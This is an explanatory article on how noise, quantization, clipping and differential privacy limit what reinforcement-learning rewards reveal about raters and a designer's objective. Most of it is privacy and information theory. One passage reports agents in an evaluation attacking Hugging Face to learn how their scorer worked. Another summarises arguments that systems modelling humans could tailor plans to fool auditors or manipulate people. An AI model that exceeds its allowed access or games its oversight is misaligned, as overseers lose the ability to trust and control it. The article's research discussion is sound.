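# Limiting what a reward reveals through noise, quantization and differential privacy

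## What a reward can give away, and to whom

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and error. The system acts, a person or a program scores the result, and the system adjusts to do more of what scores well. Lei, Ye and colleagues (2023), in a survey of security and privacy in the field, list uses in health care, finance, robotics and self-driving cars. The method is also now a standard stage in training chatbots. Every score is also evidence about whoever gave it. If people keep rewarding a chatbot for short answers, it learns to answer briefly, and it also learns something about those people's preferences. Several techniques limit how much the system or an onlooker can learn about the scorer from the scores. All of them degrade the training signal to some degree, and they do not all protect the same thing.

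### Learning from rewards

In the standard account, which *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) sets out at textbook length, an agent deals with an environment step by step. At each step it observes the state of things and chooses an action by its policy, the rule that takes it from what it has observed to what it does. It then receives a number, the reward. A run from a starting point to an end point is an episode. The agent's task is to find the policy with the largest expected total reward, and later rewards usually count for less:

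$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 at the start if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17, so the agent has a slight incentive to reach the reward sooner. The agent's regret is how much less it earns than a reference policy, normally the best one, would have earned.

Lei and colleagues give the example of a robot looking for an object on a grid with obstacles. From its square, moving up, left or right runs into an obstacle and may earn a lower reward, while moving down brings the robot closer to the object and earns a higher one. After trying each direction once, the robot knows roughly where the object is, which in this case is what the reward's designer meant to disclose.

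Rewards come from a reward source, which is a person, group or program together with the objective it judges by. Each judgement the source makes is called a label. A label is either a score, such as seven out of ten, a pass or fail verdict from a checker, such as a program that runs tests on code, or a comparison, in which a rater reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one.

A comparison contains no number, so the trainer has to infer one. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, which supposes that each answer has a hidden reward r and that raters choose more consistently the further apart two rewards are. In the form that Chowdhury, Zhou and Natarajan (2023), in *Differentially Private Reward Estimation with Preference Feedback*, use, the probability that a rater facing prompt x picks answer A over answer B is

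$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)} + e^{r(x,B)}}$$

The chance that a rater prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between the two answers' rewards. It is 50% if the rewards are equal, 73% if the first answer's reward is higher by 1, and 95% if it is higher by 3. Adding ten points to every reward would not change these chances, so the trainer cannot learn the absolute level of a reward from comparisons. The trainer can learn the sizes of the gaps between rewards, but only because raters are inconsistent. If raters always picked the better answer, the trainer would learn only the ranking.

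*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) as fitting a reward model to people's comparisons and then training a language model to score well on that reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the raters with an automatic checker, so it suits work such as mathematics and code, where a program can test the answer.

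### Counting the information

To say how much a label gives away, one needs a unit. Information theory starts from entropy, a measure of uncertainty: for a quantity Y that takes the value y with probability p(y), the entropy is H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log p(y). With logarithms to base 2 the answer comes out in bits, with natural logarithms in nats. Mutual information is the drop in entropy when a second quantity Z becomes known, as in the definition that *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives:

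$$I(Y;Z) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid Z)$$

Suppose someone tosses a fair coin out of sight and reports the result. Before the report, a listener's uncertainty is 1 bit. A report that is always right removes all of it, so the mutual information between coin and report is 1 bit. If the reporter ignores the coin and says "heads" or "tails" at random, the mutual information is zero. If the report is right three times out of four, the remaining uncertainty is 0.81 bits and the mutual information is 0.19 bits.

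If three people in the last case see the same coin and report on it independently, each right three times out of four, their reports together carry 0.45 bits about the coin. With 25 such reporters, the majority is right more than 99 times in 100, even though each report alone still reveals little. Labels reveal a reward source's objective in roughly the same way.

A label's format limits how much information it can carry. A pass-or-fail verdict or a choice between two answers carries at most 1 bit, and a score on a ten-point scale carries at most about 3.3 bits. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) applies the same reasoning to a whole training set. It compares the true reward, which is what the designer wants, with the proxy reward that the system builds from the designer's choices. If those choices reach the system as a k-bit message, and the proxy depends on the true reward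 only through that message, then the mutual information between the two rewards is at most k bits. Ten thousand comparisons can therefore transmit at most ten thousand bits about the objective, and in practice far fewer, because raters disagree and many comparisons repeat one another.

### One label, one rater, or the objective

A figure in bits means little without a definition of the secret. The narrowest definition is a single label. Chowdhury and colleagues treat the prompt and the two answers as public, since they usually come from an existing collection, and the rater's choice as private, since it expresses a personal preference. This division is reasonable. If the prompt concerns abortion law and the two answers lean in opposite directions, choosing one comes close to declaring a political view. They require that changing any one label should barely change the reward estimate a training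 method produces.

A rater, however, usually provides more than one label. Someone who works through a thousand comparisons brings the same tastes, opinions and first language to all of them, so an observer who learns almost nothing from each label may still learn a lot from the thousand, just as 25 unreliable reports of a coin toss can together reveal the result. Protecting everything one person contributed is therefore a stronger requirement than protecting each label, and it takes more noise because a thousand labels can change the trained system much more than one can.

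The objective behind all the labels is a different kind of secret. It might be a company's idea of a helpful answer, or the value that a park authority puts on each herd of elephants. No single label contains it, and removing any one rater would leave it unchanged. Chowdhury and colleagues represent the objective as a list of d numbers, θ*, which weight the features of an answer to give its reward. Every rater's choice depends on θ*. Their method aims to estimate θ* as accurately as possible while concealing the individual choices, so the better it works, the less it protects θ* itself.

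Concealing the objective also conflicts with the purpose of training, because a system cannot pursue an objective it has learned nothing about. Concealing a rater does not create this conflict, since the system can do without any particular person's opinion. Part of an objective can still be hidden when a task requires only some facts about it. The robot on the grid, for example, needs to know which direction to go but not why anyone wants the object.

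### An onlooker and the system itself

Who is trying to read the secret also matters. One possible reader is an outsider who studies the trained policy by watching what the system does or questioning it. Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024), in *Preserving the Privacy of Reward Functions in MDPs through Deception*, consider an observer who works backwards from an agent's actions to the rewards that would explain them. This is known as inverse reinforcement learning and is here called reward reconstruction. Lei and colleagues classify it as a privacy attack on reinforcement learning.

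For small problems, one can calculate the most such an observer could learn. With n states and m actions, there are mⁿ policies that assign one action to each state. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) considers a case where nearly every environment has exactly one optimal policy, and finds that learning which policy is optimal gives n log m bits about the environment. With ten states and four actions, that is 20 bits. A policy of this kind can also reveal at most n log m bits about the reward, because there are only mⁿ such policies. A language model has so many possible prompts that this limit has no practical use.

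The other reader is the trained system. It doesn't have to infer the rewards from behaviour, because they shaped it directly, including rewards for actions it later gave up. It may therefore hold more information about the reward source than its behaviour reveals. Information passes from the objective to the labels, then to the system's parameters, and then to its behaviour. If there is no other route, no stage can add information about the objective. A limit on the labels therefore restricts what both the system and the onlooker can learn, whereas a limit on behaviour, such as training an agent to act misleadingly, restricts only the onlooker.

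A model can often learn about its raters or its scorer from sources other than the reward. Much of what a language model can guess about its raters comes from the human writing it was trained on before it received any reward. An agent with access to computers may also search for information about how it is scored. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that when agents in an OpenAI evaluation attacked the AI company Hugging Face, they seemed driven mainly by wanting to understand the automated scorer rather than to steal answer keys. Coarser or noisier rewards would not have prevented them from seeking that information elsewhere.

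### Why people want limits

The most familiar reason to limit what a reward reveals is to protect raters' privacy. Chowdhury and colleagues point out that an attack at any stage, from the collection of comparisons to the final policy, could expose what individual people said, and they refer to reported privacy breaches affecting raters since the release of ChatGPT. Some raters may not trust the organisation that collects their answers, so their labels have to be randomised before they submit them (the local model of privacy). Raters who do trust the collector can submit true labels and let it add noise during training (the central model), which generally reduces accuracy less.

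Owners of a system may themselves want to conceal what it optimizes. Chirra and colleagues describe forest rangers who plan patrols around animal populations. A poacher who watches the patrols could infer which areas the rangers value most, and therefore where the animals are. Police forces that weight districts by crime rates and wealth face a similar risk. An observer who knows an agent's reward may even be able to manipulate the agent into unwanted behaviour. In all these cases the secret is the objective, so protecting single labels would not help the rangers.

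A more speculative motive comes from research on the safety of very capable AI. *Thoughts on Human Models* (Kumar and Garrabrant, 2019) argues that researchers should put more effort into systems that do not model humans at all. Its leading argument is about audits. Suppose a system designs a transit network for a new city, and people inspect the plan in a simulation before building anything. If the system knows nothing about human judgement, the inspectors' approval is decent evidence that the plan is good. But if the system has learned what people approve of, the plan may look good because the system fitted it to the inspectors. The paper describes this as an increase in the mutual information between a system's outputs and the process that audits them, which means the audit is no longer independent.

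They also argue that a system that pursues the wrong goal because of an ordinary programming error seems less dangerous if the goal concerns puzzles than if it concerns human preferences. With human preferences, a reversed sign could make the system avoid what people want. Accurate knowledge of people is also most of what a system would need to manipulate them.

Kumar and Garrabrant do not present these arguments as decisive, and they list the difficulties. Human preferences are the main source of information about what would be useful, so a system without them is hard to put to work. Even abstract tasks leak information about people, since a set of puzzles carries traces of its designers. Avoiding human models also does not make the audit fully reliable, because engineers who reject bad-looking designs and debug the system slowly select for designs that get past them, though Kumar and Garrabrant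 expect this pressure to be weaker.

Limiting what rewards reveal about people also weakens oversight. Feedback on results alone, such as whether a predicted protein structure matches the measured one, need contain little about people. Feedback on how a system reasoned contains much more, because a human has to judge the reasoning, but many researchers consider this supervision one of the better safeguards available. The choice of task probably matters more than the source of the feedback, since a system that writes advertisements will learn about people however its trainers deliver the rewards.

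The sharpest conflict is with *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, which argues that safe behaviour would require an impractically large number of bits about the true reward. On that view, withholding information about what people want is itself hazardous. The two positions are easier to reconcile than they look if the system has a narrow task that can be specified without reference to human preferences, but hard to reconcile if its task is broad. Kumar and Garrabrant also remark that modelling humans is worth doing very well if it is a good idea, and best avoided entirely if it is not. This is in tension with partial measures, which leave a system with imprecise information about its reward source. The case for making a reward less precise is much more straightforward when the aim is to protect a rater.

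The measures all work by degrading the reward. Engineers can round it to a few allowed values and cut off the extremes. They can flip some labels at random, so that no single label is reliable evidence of what a rater thought. Or they can add noise under a formal privacy budget, as in differential privacy, which guarantees that changing one record changes the probability of any output by at most a set factor.

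## How a privacy budget becomes a limit in bits

Differential privacy rests on a comparison between two datasets that differ in one record. Let M be a procedure that involves chance, such as a training run with noise in it, and let x and x′ be the two datasets, which the literature calls neighbours. Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023), in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, use the standard definition: M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbours and every set S of possible outputs,

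$$P[M(x) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \, P[M(x') \in S] + \delta$$

Under pure differential privacy, where δ is zero, changing one record can make any output at most e^ε times as likely. That factor is 1.1 at ε = 0.1, 2.7 at ε = 1 and 55 at ε = 4. Someone who starts with even odds on a hidden pass-or-fail label and then sees the output can guess the label correctly at most 52.5%, 73% or 98% of the time, respectively. These limits hold only if the other labels give no clue to the hidden one, but with rewards they often do.

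A δ above zero allows rare failures. For a one-bit label, Steinke and colleagues show that no (ε, δ)-private procedure reveals more than a worst-case procedure that discloses the label outright with probability δ and otherwise reports it correctly with odds of e^ε to 1. At δ = 10⁻⁵, this worst-case procedure discloses an average of one label outright per 100,000.

The meaning of a quoted ε depends on which of two conventions defines "neighbour". Steinke and colleagues mostly treat two datasets as neighbours if adding or removing one record turns one into the other. Cuff and Yu (2016), in *Differential Privacy as a Mutual Information Constraint*, instead change the value of one record and keep the number of records fixed. Changing a value amounts to one removal and one addition, so a budget of ε under the add-or-remove convention only guarantees 2ε under the change-of-value convention. Changing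 a value is the natural choice for rewards, because the prompt and the answers stay fixed and only the rater's verdict differs. The figures below use this convention unless otherwise stated.

*Differential Privacy versus Quantitative Information Flow* (Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2010) describes an earlier goal, stronger than differential privacy, that Dalenius proposed. Under that goal, nobody should be able to learn anything about an individual from a database that they could not learn without it. Dwork proved that no useful database can meet this goal. If a set of comparisons shows that doctors prefer cautious answers, readers learn something about every doctor, including those who never rated anything. Differential privacy permits this inference because the inference doesn't depend on any one record.

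### Noise, repetition and groups

The amount of noise a procedure needs depends on its sensitivity, the largest amount by which one record can change the result. Alvim and colleagues describe the usual method for pure differential privacy, which adds noise from a Laplace distribution (a two-sided exponential curve) whose width is the sensitivity divided by ε. Suppose a company publishes the share of 10,000 answers that raters approved. One label can move this share by 0.0001, so at ε = 1 the average error is also 0.0001, or a hundredth of a percentage point. The published share is therefore nearly exact but gives little evidence about any single label.

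A reward without a maximum or minimum has unlimited sensitivity, so engineers have to clip it before any finite amount of this noise can cover it. Gaussian noise also works, but only with a δ above zero. Steinke and colleagues calculate that adding Gaussian noise with a variance of 4 to a label that is either −1 or 1 gives ε = 4.38 at δ = 10⁻⁵.

Budgets add up when someone uses the same labels repeatedly. Ten results at ε = 0.5 each have a combined ε of at most 5, provided each uses fresh noise. Cuff and Yu show why this condition matters with an example in which one release hides a record by adding a random number to it, and a second release discloses that number. Each release is uninformative alone, but together they disclose the record. Budgets don't add up this way for results that use separate sets of labels, because each label affects only one result.

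The main practical reason to accept a nonzero δ is that ε then grows more slowly over repeated analyses. Rogers, Roth and colleagues (2016), in *Max-Information, Differential Privacy, and Post-Selection Hypothesis Testing*, note that ε grows in proportion to the number of analyses under pure differential privacy, but only with the square root of that number if a small δ is allowed. The ε for a hundred analyses is then about ten times the ε for one. Training a neural network uses its data in thousands of small updates, so the reduction in ε is large, and nearly all private training relies on it.

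Groups of records get weaker protection than single ones. If two datasets differ in k records, pure differential privacy limits the ratio of probabilities to e^(kε). A rater who contributed 1,000 labels at ε = 1 therefore has a group budget of 1,000, which is no protection at all. The allowance for failures grows even faster, by the factor that Cuff and Yu give:

$$\delta_k = \frac{e^{k\varepsilon}-1}{e^{\varepsilon}-1}\,\delta$$

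With ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, ten labels are enough to raise the allowance to about 0.13.

The remaining property, called post-processing, is that nobody can undo the protection by further computation without returning to the original data. This holds however skilled or well equipped they are.

### Who sees the raw rewards

Post-processing also applies to the trained system. If a private training run produced its weights, whatever the system infers from them stays within the budget, however capable it is. But this covers only information that reaches the system through the weights. If trainers put the scores in its prompt, or it finds them in a log file, the only noise that helps is noise added to the scores before the system sees them.

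So one has to ask where the noise enters, and who handles the rewards before it does. There are three common arrangements.

| Model | Where the noise enters | Who sees the raw rewards | What the budget covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | At the reward source, before it submits anything | Only the reward source | Everything the learner receives |
| Central | Inside the learner's calculations | The learner and whoever runs it | What the learner releases, such as trained weights |
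| Joint | Inside the learner's calculations | The learner and whoever runs it | What all other users see, but not what the user concerned sees |

Joint differential privacy suits a service that learns from many users in turn. Advice that fits a user has to depend on that user's own rewards, but the service can limit how much those rewards influence the advice everyone else gets.

A language model is usually separate from its learner, which is ordinary training software that reads the labels and adjusts the weights. The model has only the weights, so central noise can limit how much information about a label reaches it. But an agent that records its past rewards and consults them when choosing what to do is both the learner and the trained system. It has access to everything the learner can read under central differential privacy, so only local noise limits the information it can get.

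Local noise protects a person less when they answer several related questions, because a randomized answer about one attribute also reveals something about the others. *The Hidden Cost of Correlation* (2025) gives an upper limit on the total leakage about an attribute by adding the leakage from the randomized report on that attribute to the leakage from reports on correlated attributes. Suppose a rater answers nine rewordings of one question, and local noise at ε = 1 leaves each report correct 73% of the time. If the true answer is the same throughout, the majority of the nine reports is correct 93% of the time.

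### Ceilings on what labels can carry

The simplest limit in bits comes from the number of values a reward can take, and it applies even without noise. A pass-or-fail verdict, for example, carries at most 1 bit. As Alvim and colleagues explain, the entropy of a quantity with k possible values is at most log₂ k, which it reaches when all the values are equally likely, and the mutual information between two quantities cannot exceed the entropy of either. A reward with k values therefore carries at most log₂ k bits about anything, and n rewards carry at most n log₂ k. Actual rewards often carry much less. A checker that passes 99 answers in 100 delivers at most 0.08 bits per verdict on average.

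Differential privacy gives a different ceiling, and the derivation is short. Write X for the list of n labels and Y for the output. Their mutual information is the average of a logarithm:

$$I(X;Y) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{P(Y \mid X)}{P(Y)}\right]$$

Two lists of n labels differ in at most n places, so under pure differential privacy an output can be at most e^(nε) times as likely under one list as under another. The denominator P(Y) is a weighted average over all possible lists, so the fraction is also at most e^(nε), and its logarithm is at most nε. Cuff and Yu state the bound as min{nε, (nε)²} nats, where the squared term matters only if nε is below 1. The bound holds for any prior distribution of labels, even if the labels depend on one another. Rogers and colleagues bound the worst case rather than the average, showing that no output can make a particular list of labels more than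 e^(nε) times as probable as it was beforehand.

If the labels are independent of one another, the ceiling is lower. Steinke and colleagues cite earlier work that puts it at ½ε² nats per label for pure differential privacy. For independent labels that are as likely to be a pass as a fail, they prove a tighter limit, which also allows for δ:

$$I(X;Y) \le n\delta\log 2 + n(1-\delta)\left(\log 2 - \log(1+e^{-\varepsilon}) - \frac{\varepsilon}{e^{\varepsilon}+1}\right)$$

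The expression in brackets is at most ε²/8. The square appears because a slight tilt in the odds points to the wrong answer nearly as often as to the right one, so most of the benefit cancels. If the n labels are all copies of one answer, the tilts can add up before they are squared, which gives a total on the order of (nε)² rather than nε².

The differences are large. For 10,000 pass-or-fail labels and δ = 0, the ceilings in bits are as follows.

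| ε | Labels related in any way | Independent labels | Independent labels, pass and fail equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14,427 | 7,213 | 1,601 |
| 0.1 | 1,443 | 72 | 18 |
| 0.01 | 144 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| 0.001 | 14 | 0.007 | 0.002 |

For one-bit labels, the ceiling that holds however the labels are related is below one bit per label only when ε is under 0.69. At ε = 1, it adds no restriction, since 10,000 pass-or-fail labels already cannot carry more than 10,000 bits.

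The figures in the right-hand column also hold for strongly related labels if each label gets its own noise before submission. Each report then depends only on its own label and noise, so the total information is at most the sum of what the reports could carry separately. For the same ε, this local noise can therefore put a far lower limit on the total information about the labels than central noise does, but it also leaves the learner with correspondingly less to learn from.

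A training run may leak less than its budget allows. Steinke and colleagues included or excluded each of a set of examples by an independent coin toss, then trained an image classifier with a proven ε of 4 under the add-or-remove convention. They then guessed which of the examples had been used. Even with access to the intermediate weights, their guesses were only accurate enough to rule out an ε below 1.8, so the true value for that run lay between 1.8 and 4. The gap may be due as much to a weak guessing method as to a loose proven bound.

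A small number of bits does not imply differential privacy, so the conversion works in only one direction. Mutual information is an average, and Alvim and colleagues show that it can approach zero while ε grows without limit. This happens, for instance, if an output reveals a very rare answer whenever that answer occurs. The rater who gave the answer loses all privacy, but the average hardly changes. This makes ε the better measure for protecting people. A limit in bits is more relevant to an objective, although an average can hide a bad case there too.

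### What a small δ can let through

The ceiling of nε nats relies on δ being exactly zero. De (2011), in *Lower bounds in differential privacy*, proves that with any positive δ that isn't extraordinarily small, differential privacy may imply no useful limit on the total information at all. The proof constructs an example:

1. Take a large family of databases, each a string of n bits, such that any two members differ in at least a fixed fraction of their entries. For a small number η, the family can have 2^((1−η)n) members, so naming one of them takes (1−η)n bits.
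2. Pick one member at random as the true database.
3. Ask a question whose answer consists of 80n numbers, designed so that different members of the family give answers far apart from each other.
4. Add enough Gaussian noise for (ε, δ)-differential privacy. The noise is still small next to the gaps between the answers, so the nearest answer almost always identifies the database.

The output then reveals at least (1−2η)n of the n bits. This works for any ε between 0 and 1, even with a δ that shrinks exponentially as n grows. The δ of 10⁻⁵ commonly used in practice is much larger.

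A procedure can satisfy the definition and still disclose nearly everything because the definition directly compares only neighbours, which differ in one entry, and no two members of the family are that close. Pure differential privacy still connects distant members through the group bound of e^(kε) for databases that differ in k entries. With a positive δ, the allowance for failures also multiplies as k grows. When k equals the distance between two members, the allowance is so large that the inequality no longer excludes anything.

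This does not contradict the formula of Steinke and colleagues, which applies to independent labels. The entries in De's databases are strongly dependent, since anyone who knows all but one of them can work out the last. Rogers and colleagues prove an upper bound for (ε, δ)-differential privacy when the records are independent draws from one distribution, and they cite De's construction as the reason no such bound can hold for every distribution.

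Their second result shows that even a short message about independent records can make them dependent on each other for anyone who has read it. After a first procedure releases such a message, this dependence allows a second, (ε, δ)-private procedure to release enough to reconstruct the whole dataset exactly. Running the private procedure first avoids the problem. For a reward dataset, this suggests caution about publishing even brief summaries of the labels before private training.

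Labels that come from a single objective are dependent from the start. Suppose 20 bits would specify the objective, so there are about a million candidates, and raters apply it consistently. Then only about a million of the 2^10,000 conceivable lists of 10,000 verdicts could occur. If the candidates have little in common, any two of those lists differ in thousands of places. De's family is much denser, but it also has a limited number of possible lists, none of them close to another. Applying the ceilings for independent labels here would require further argument.

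### One label, given all the others

Cuff and Yu restate differential privacy in a way that makes the problem easy to see. Write X₁ to Xₙ for the records and X₋ᵢ for all of them except the i-th. Their condition is

$$I(X_i;\, Y \mid X_{-i}) \le \varepsilon \ \text{nats}$$

for every record i and every distribution of the data. It limits what the output adds about one record for an observer who already knows all the others. The condition is weaker than pure differential privacy and stronger than the (ε, δ) kind. If the records or the outputs have a finite number of possible values, as pass-or-fail labels do, it is equivalent to the (ε, δ) kind. Equivalence here means that making the parameters of one definition small enough makes those of the other as small as one likes. The numbers themselves do not match.

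Differential privacy limits what an observer who already knows every record but one can learn about the remaining record. This is a sensible standard for recruiting raters, because a rater decides only whether to contribute their own answers. But an observer who starts with less knowledge may learn more. In an example from Cuff and Yu, n records are all copies of the same fair coin toss, and someone publishes their average with Laplace noise. If n is large, the noise is negligible, so the average reveals the toss and therefore about 1 bit about each record. The quantity that differential privacy limits is still zero, because an observer who knew the other n−1 records already knew the remaining one.

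If 10,000 raters follow the same rulebook, and it requires them to fail a certain kind of answer, a differentially private average of their votes will reveal the rule, and therefore how each of them voted.

*Constructing Privacy Channels from Information Channels* (2019) reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. It proves that ε-differential privacy is equivalent to a limit on the information an adversary can gain about each record, assuming the adversary's prior knowledge treats the records as independent. It then argues that a definition without this assumption would be more reasonable. That objection is strong if the secret is a shared rule, but weaker if the aim is to reassure one rater, who could not have kept the rule secret by declining to take part.

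The objective's share of the information can be separated out. Write θ for the objective, and suppose that it affects the output only through the labels. Then

$$I(X;Y) = I(\theta;Y) + I(X;Y \mid \theta)$$

The left side is everything the output reveals about the labels. On the right, I(θ;Y) is what it reveals about the objective, and I(X;Y | θ) is what it reveals about the particular labels to someone who already knows the objective. Given the objective, the labels vary mostly because individual raters are inconsistent, and this inconsistency is roughly independent from one label to the next. The lower ceilings for independent labels therefore apply to I(X;Y | θ) but not to I(θ;Y). For I(θ;Y), central noise gives only the nε ceiling of pure differential privacy, or no ceiling if δ is above zero.

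In *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?*, Brown, Bun and colleagues (2021) analyse the same two quantities for machine learning in general, with the source of the data in place of the objective. A learner with plenty of data can produce a model that depends only on the source, so the model holds a great deal of information about the source and almost none about the particular sample. In reward training, such a model would expose the objective completely while protecting the individual labels almost perfectly.

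With scarce data, the two are harder to separate. Brown and colleagues construct prediction problems with many small subgroups, a large share of which appear only once in the data. They prove that any learner close to the best possible accuracy has to store nearly all the information in many of those single examples, including details irrelevant to the task, because it cannot distinguish them from the relevant ones. In experiments on artificial data, simple attacks on the trained models recovered over 97% of the bits of such examples on average. Differential privacy limits this kind of storage, so a private learner must be less accurate on the rare cases. A preference that appears in only one comparison in the dataset is likely to be lost.

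### Ten thousand labels and a 20-bit objective

In the earlier example, 20 bits can specify the objective. If the learner receives 10,000 pass-or-fail labels under pure differential privacy at ε = 1, the ceiling is 10,000 nats, or about 14,400 bits. That is about 700 times what the objective requires, so this budget does not guarantee that any part of the objective stays hidden.

An explicit procedure can prove that the objective leaks, which a high ceiling alone does not. The learner counts how many of the 10,000 labels each of the million candidate objectives agrees with, then picks a candidate at random with probability proportional to e^(ε × count / 2). Changing one label changes each count by at most 1, so it changes each candidate's weight, and the sum of all the weights, by a factor of at most e^(ε/2). The procedure is therefore ε-differentially private. If the raters are consistent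 and any two candidates disagree on half the prompts, the true objective agrees with all 10,000 labels and each of the others agrees with about 5,000.

At ε = 0.01, this procedure picks the true objective more than 99.9% of the time. Under the same budget, someone guessing a single label from the output could expect to be right at most 50.25% of the time, if they knew none of the other labels and had no reason to think the labels were related. At ε = 0.001, the procedure finds the true objective only about once in 86,000 attempts, which is better than picking at random from a million candidates but useless for training.

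Local noise hides more at the same budget, but ε = 1 is still far too high to hide the objective. At that setting, each rater submits a randomized label that is correct 73% of the time, and about 320 labels are enough to identify the objective with 99% confidence, under the same assumptions. At ε = 0.1, all 10,000 randomized labels together carry at most 18 bits, slightly less than is needed to identify the objective.

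To get a guarantee below 20 bits from the general ceiling of nε, the budget would have to be under about 0.0014 per label. The ceiling covers everything the output reveals about the labels, including the information about the objective that the learner was supposed to use. A stricter definition would require similar outputs from every pair of datasets, not only from neighbours. Cuff and Yu show that this would limit the total to ε nats regardless of the number of labels, but they note that the output would be of very little use.

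## Rounding and clipping rewards

Engineers began rounding rewards and clipping them to a fixed range mainly to save bandwidth and keep neural network training stable, not for secrecy. Most of the research therefore measures how well agents learn from coarse rewards and hardly mentions privacy. It is still good evidence about what coarse rewards reveal, because an agent can learn to act on a difference in reward only if the rewards it receives preserve that difference.

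### Random rounding and fixed thresholds

Suppose a reward source scores an answer at 0.63 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the learner may receive only a 0 or a 1. Under random rounding, the source sends 1 with probability 0.63 and 0 otherwise. One report reveals little about the score, but the average of many reports on the same score approaches 0.63. After 10,000 reports, the average is typically off by about 0.005.

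The same method works with more than two levels. If a reward r lies between neighbouring levels a and b, the source sends b with probability

$$P(b) = \frac{r-a}{b-a}$$

and a otherwise, so that the average report equals r. With levels at 0, 0.5 and 1, a score of 0.63 becomes 1 about a quarter of the time and 0.5 the rest of the time.

If the source applies a fixed threshold and sends 1 for every score above 0.5, then 0.63 and 0.9 both become 1 every time, and 10,000 reports of either score reveal no more than the first. Training a policy on these reports therefore doesn't favor an answer that scored 0.9 over one that scored 0.63.

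If the score is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, then 10,000 randomly rounded reports carry about 6 bits of information about it, while 10,000 reports made with a fixed threshold carry 1 bit. Random rounding is therefore better for learning but worse for hiding the size of a reward.

The contrast weakens when the score varies. If raters' scores for an answer scatter around 0.63, some fall below the 0.5 threshold, so the learner can infer something about the average from the share of passes. However, pass rates can rank answers wrongly. An answer that always scores 0.6 passes every time, while one that scores 1 in six cases out of ten and 0.4 in the rest passes only 60% of the time, even though its average is higher, at 0.76. Training on the thresholded scores would therefore favour the answer with the lower average.

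### How few bits a learner needs

The clearest results on rounding concern the multi-armed bandit, a simple problem in which a learner repeatedly picks one of several options and sees only that option's reward. In *Solving Multi-Arm Bandit Using a Few Bits of Communication*, Hanna, Yang and Fragouli (2021) consider a central learner that asks simple devices, such as small drones or wearable sensors, to try an option. Each device then reports the reward over a link that can carry only a few bits.

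UCB is a standard algorithm that picks the option with the highest plausible average reward. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, it can use one randomly rounded bit per reward and keep its worst-case guarantee up to a constant factor. With n rounds and k options, its regret grows no faster than √(nk log n), the same bound as with exact rewards. Rounding adds noise, but the variance of a reward in this range is at most 1/4 with or without rounding.

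Rounding rewards to one bit works badly when their range is much wider than their typical variation. Suppose rewards could lie between −100 and 100 but have a standard deviation of only 1. An option that averages 0 then produces reports of 100 half the time and −100 the other half. These reports have a standard deviation of 100, so the learner needs 10,000 times as many reports as it would unrounded rewards to estimate the average equally well. Hanna and colleagues show that the regret guarantee worsens in proportion to the range divided by the standard deviation, which here is a factor of about 100.

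Their solution, QuBan, also handles rewards with no maximum or minimum. It works as follows:

1. The learner broadcasts an estimate of the coming reward, such as the average of all rewards so far.
2. The device tries the option and measures how far the reward is from this estimate, in units of the rewards' standard deviation.
3. The device rounds that distance at random to one of the two nearest whole numbers.
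4. It sends the result in a code that uses three or four bits for values near the estimate and longer messages for distant ones.

QuBan needs an average of 3.4 bits per reward in the long run to keep regret within 1.5 times the regret with exact rewards. In simulations with 100 options, it used about 3 bits and performed about as well as 32-bit rewards, while one-bit rounding did much worse in most of the tests.

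Hanna and colleagues also prove that at least 2.2 bits are necessary if the devices have no memory and the rounding error stays small relative to the noise in the rewards. These conditions guarantee low regret, but Lau and Scarlett (2025) point out in *Quantile Multi-Armed Bandits with 1-bit Feedback* that the conditions are not necessary for it, so a scheme that violates them might need fewer bits.

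QuBan would protect privacy poorly because it preserves the information that identifies the best option and discards only detail that the learner doesn't need. Message length also reveals when a reward was unusual. Under the conditions of the 2.2-bit result, no scheme for unbounded rewards can keep every message below a fixed length, so a strict cap on message length requires clipping the rewards or accepting a larger rounding error.

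Lau and Scarlett allow only one bit per reward but let the learner choose the threshold each time, so the learner can find a fixed score by halving the remaining range with each question. For a score of 0.63, it could ask whether the score is at most 0.5 (no), then 0.75 (yes), then 0.625 (no). Ten answers locate the score to within 0.001 and carry 10 bits about it, which is more information than 10,000 randomly rounded reports would give. A reward source that relies on a threshold to hide the size of its rewards must therefore set the threshold itself and keep it fixed.

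When rewards are noisy, the learner has to repeat its questions. Lau and Scarlett's algorithm uses the answers to estimate a quantile of each option's rewards, such as the median, and drops options that are clearly worse than another. The number of trials grows with the logarithm of the ratio of the reward range to the acceptable error. With an acceptable error of 1, widening the range from 1,000 to 1,000,000 only doubles this logarithm. Lau and Scarlett also prove a lower limit on the number of trials that applies even to a learner that sees every reward exactly, and their algorithm comes close to that limit.

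Reducing each reward to one bit therefore does little harm if the goal is to find the option with the highest median reward. But that option may not have the highest average. An option that always gives a reward of 1 has a higher median than one that gives 10 40% of the time and 0 otherwise, even though the second option averages 4.

### Clipping in Atari games

Clipping became standard practice through research on Atari video games. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) describes a system that learned seven games from screen images, using the same network design and settings for each. *Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks* (2023) reports that maximum scores in Atari games range from 10 in Surround to 89 million in Video Pinball. Large rewards cause large changes to a network's weights, so a learning rate that suits one game can ruin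 training on another.

The 2013 system avoided this by changing every positive reward to 1 and every negative reward to −1 during training, and leaving zeros alone. Its designers acknowledged that this could harm performance because the agent could no longer tell large rewards from small ones. The deep Q-network (DQN), the best-known system of this kind, estimates the total future reward each action would bring, called the action's value, and usually picks the action with the highest one. It clipped rewards to between −1 and 1.

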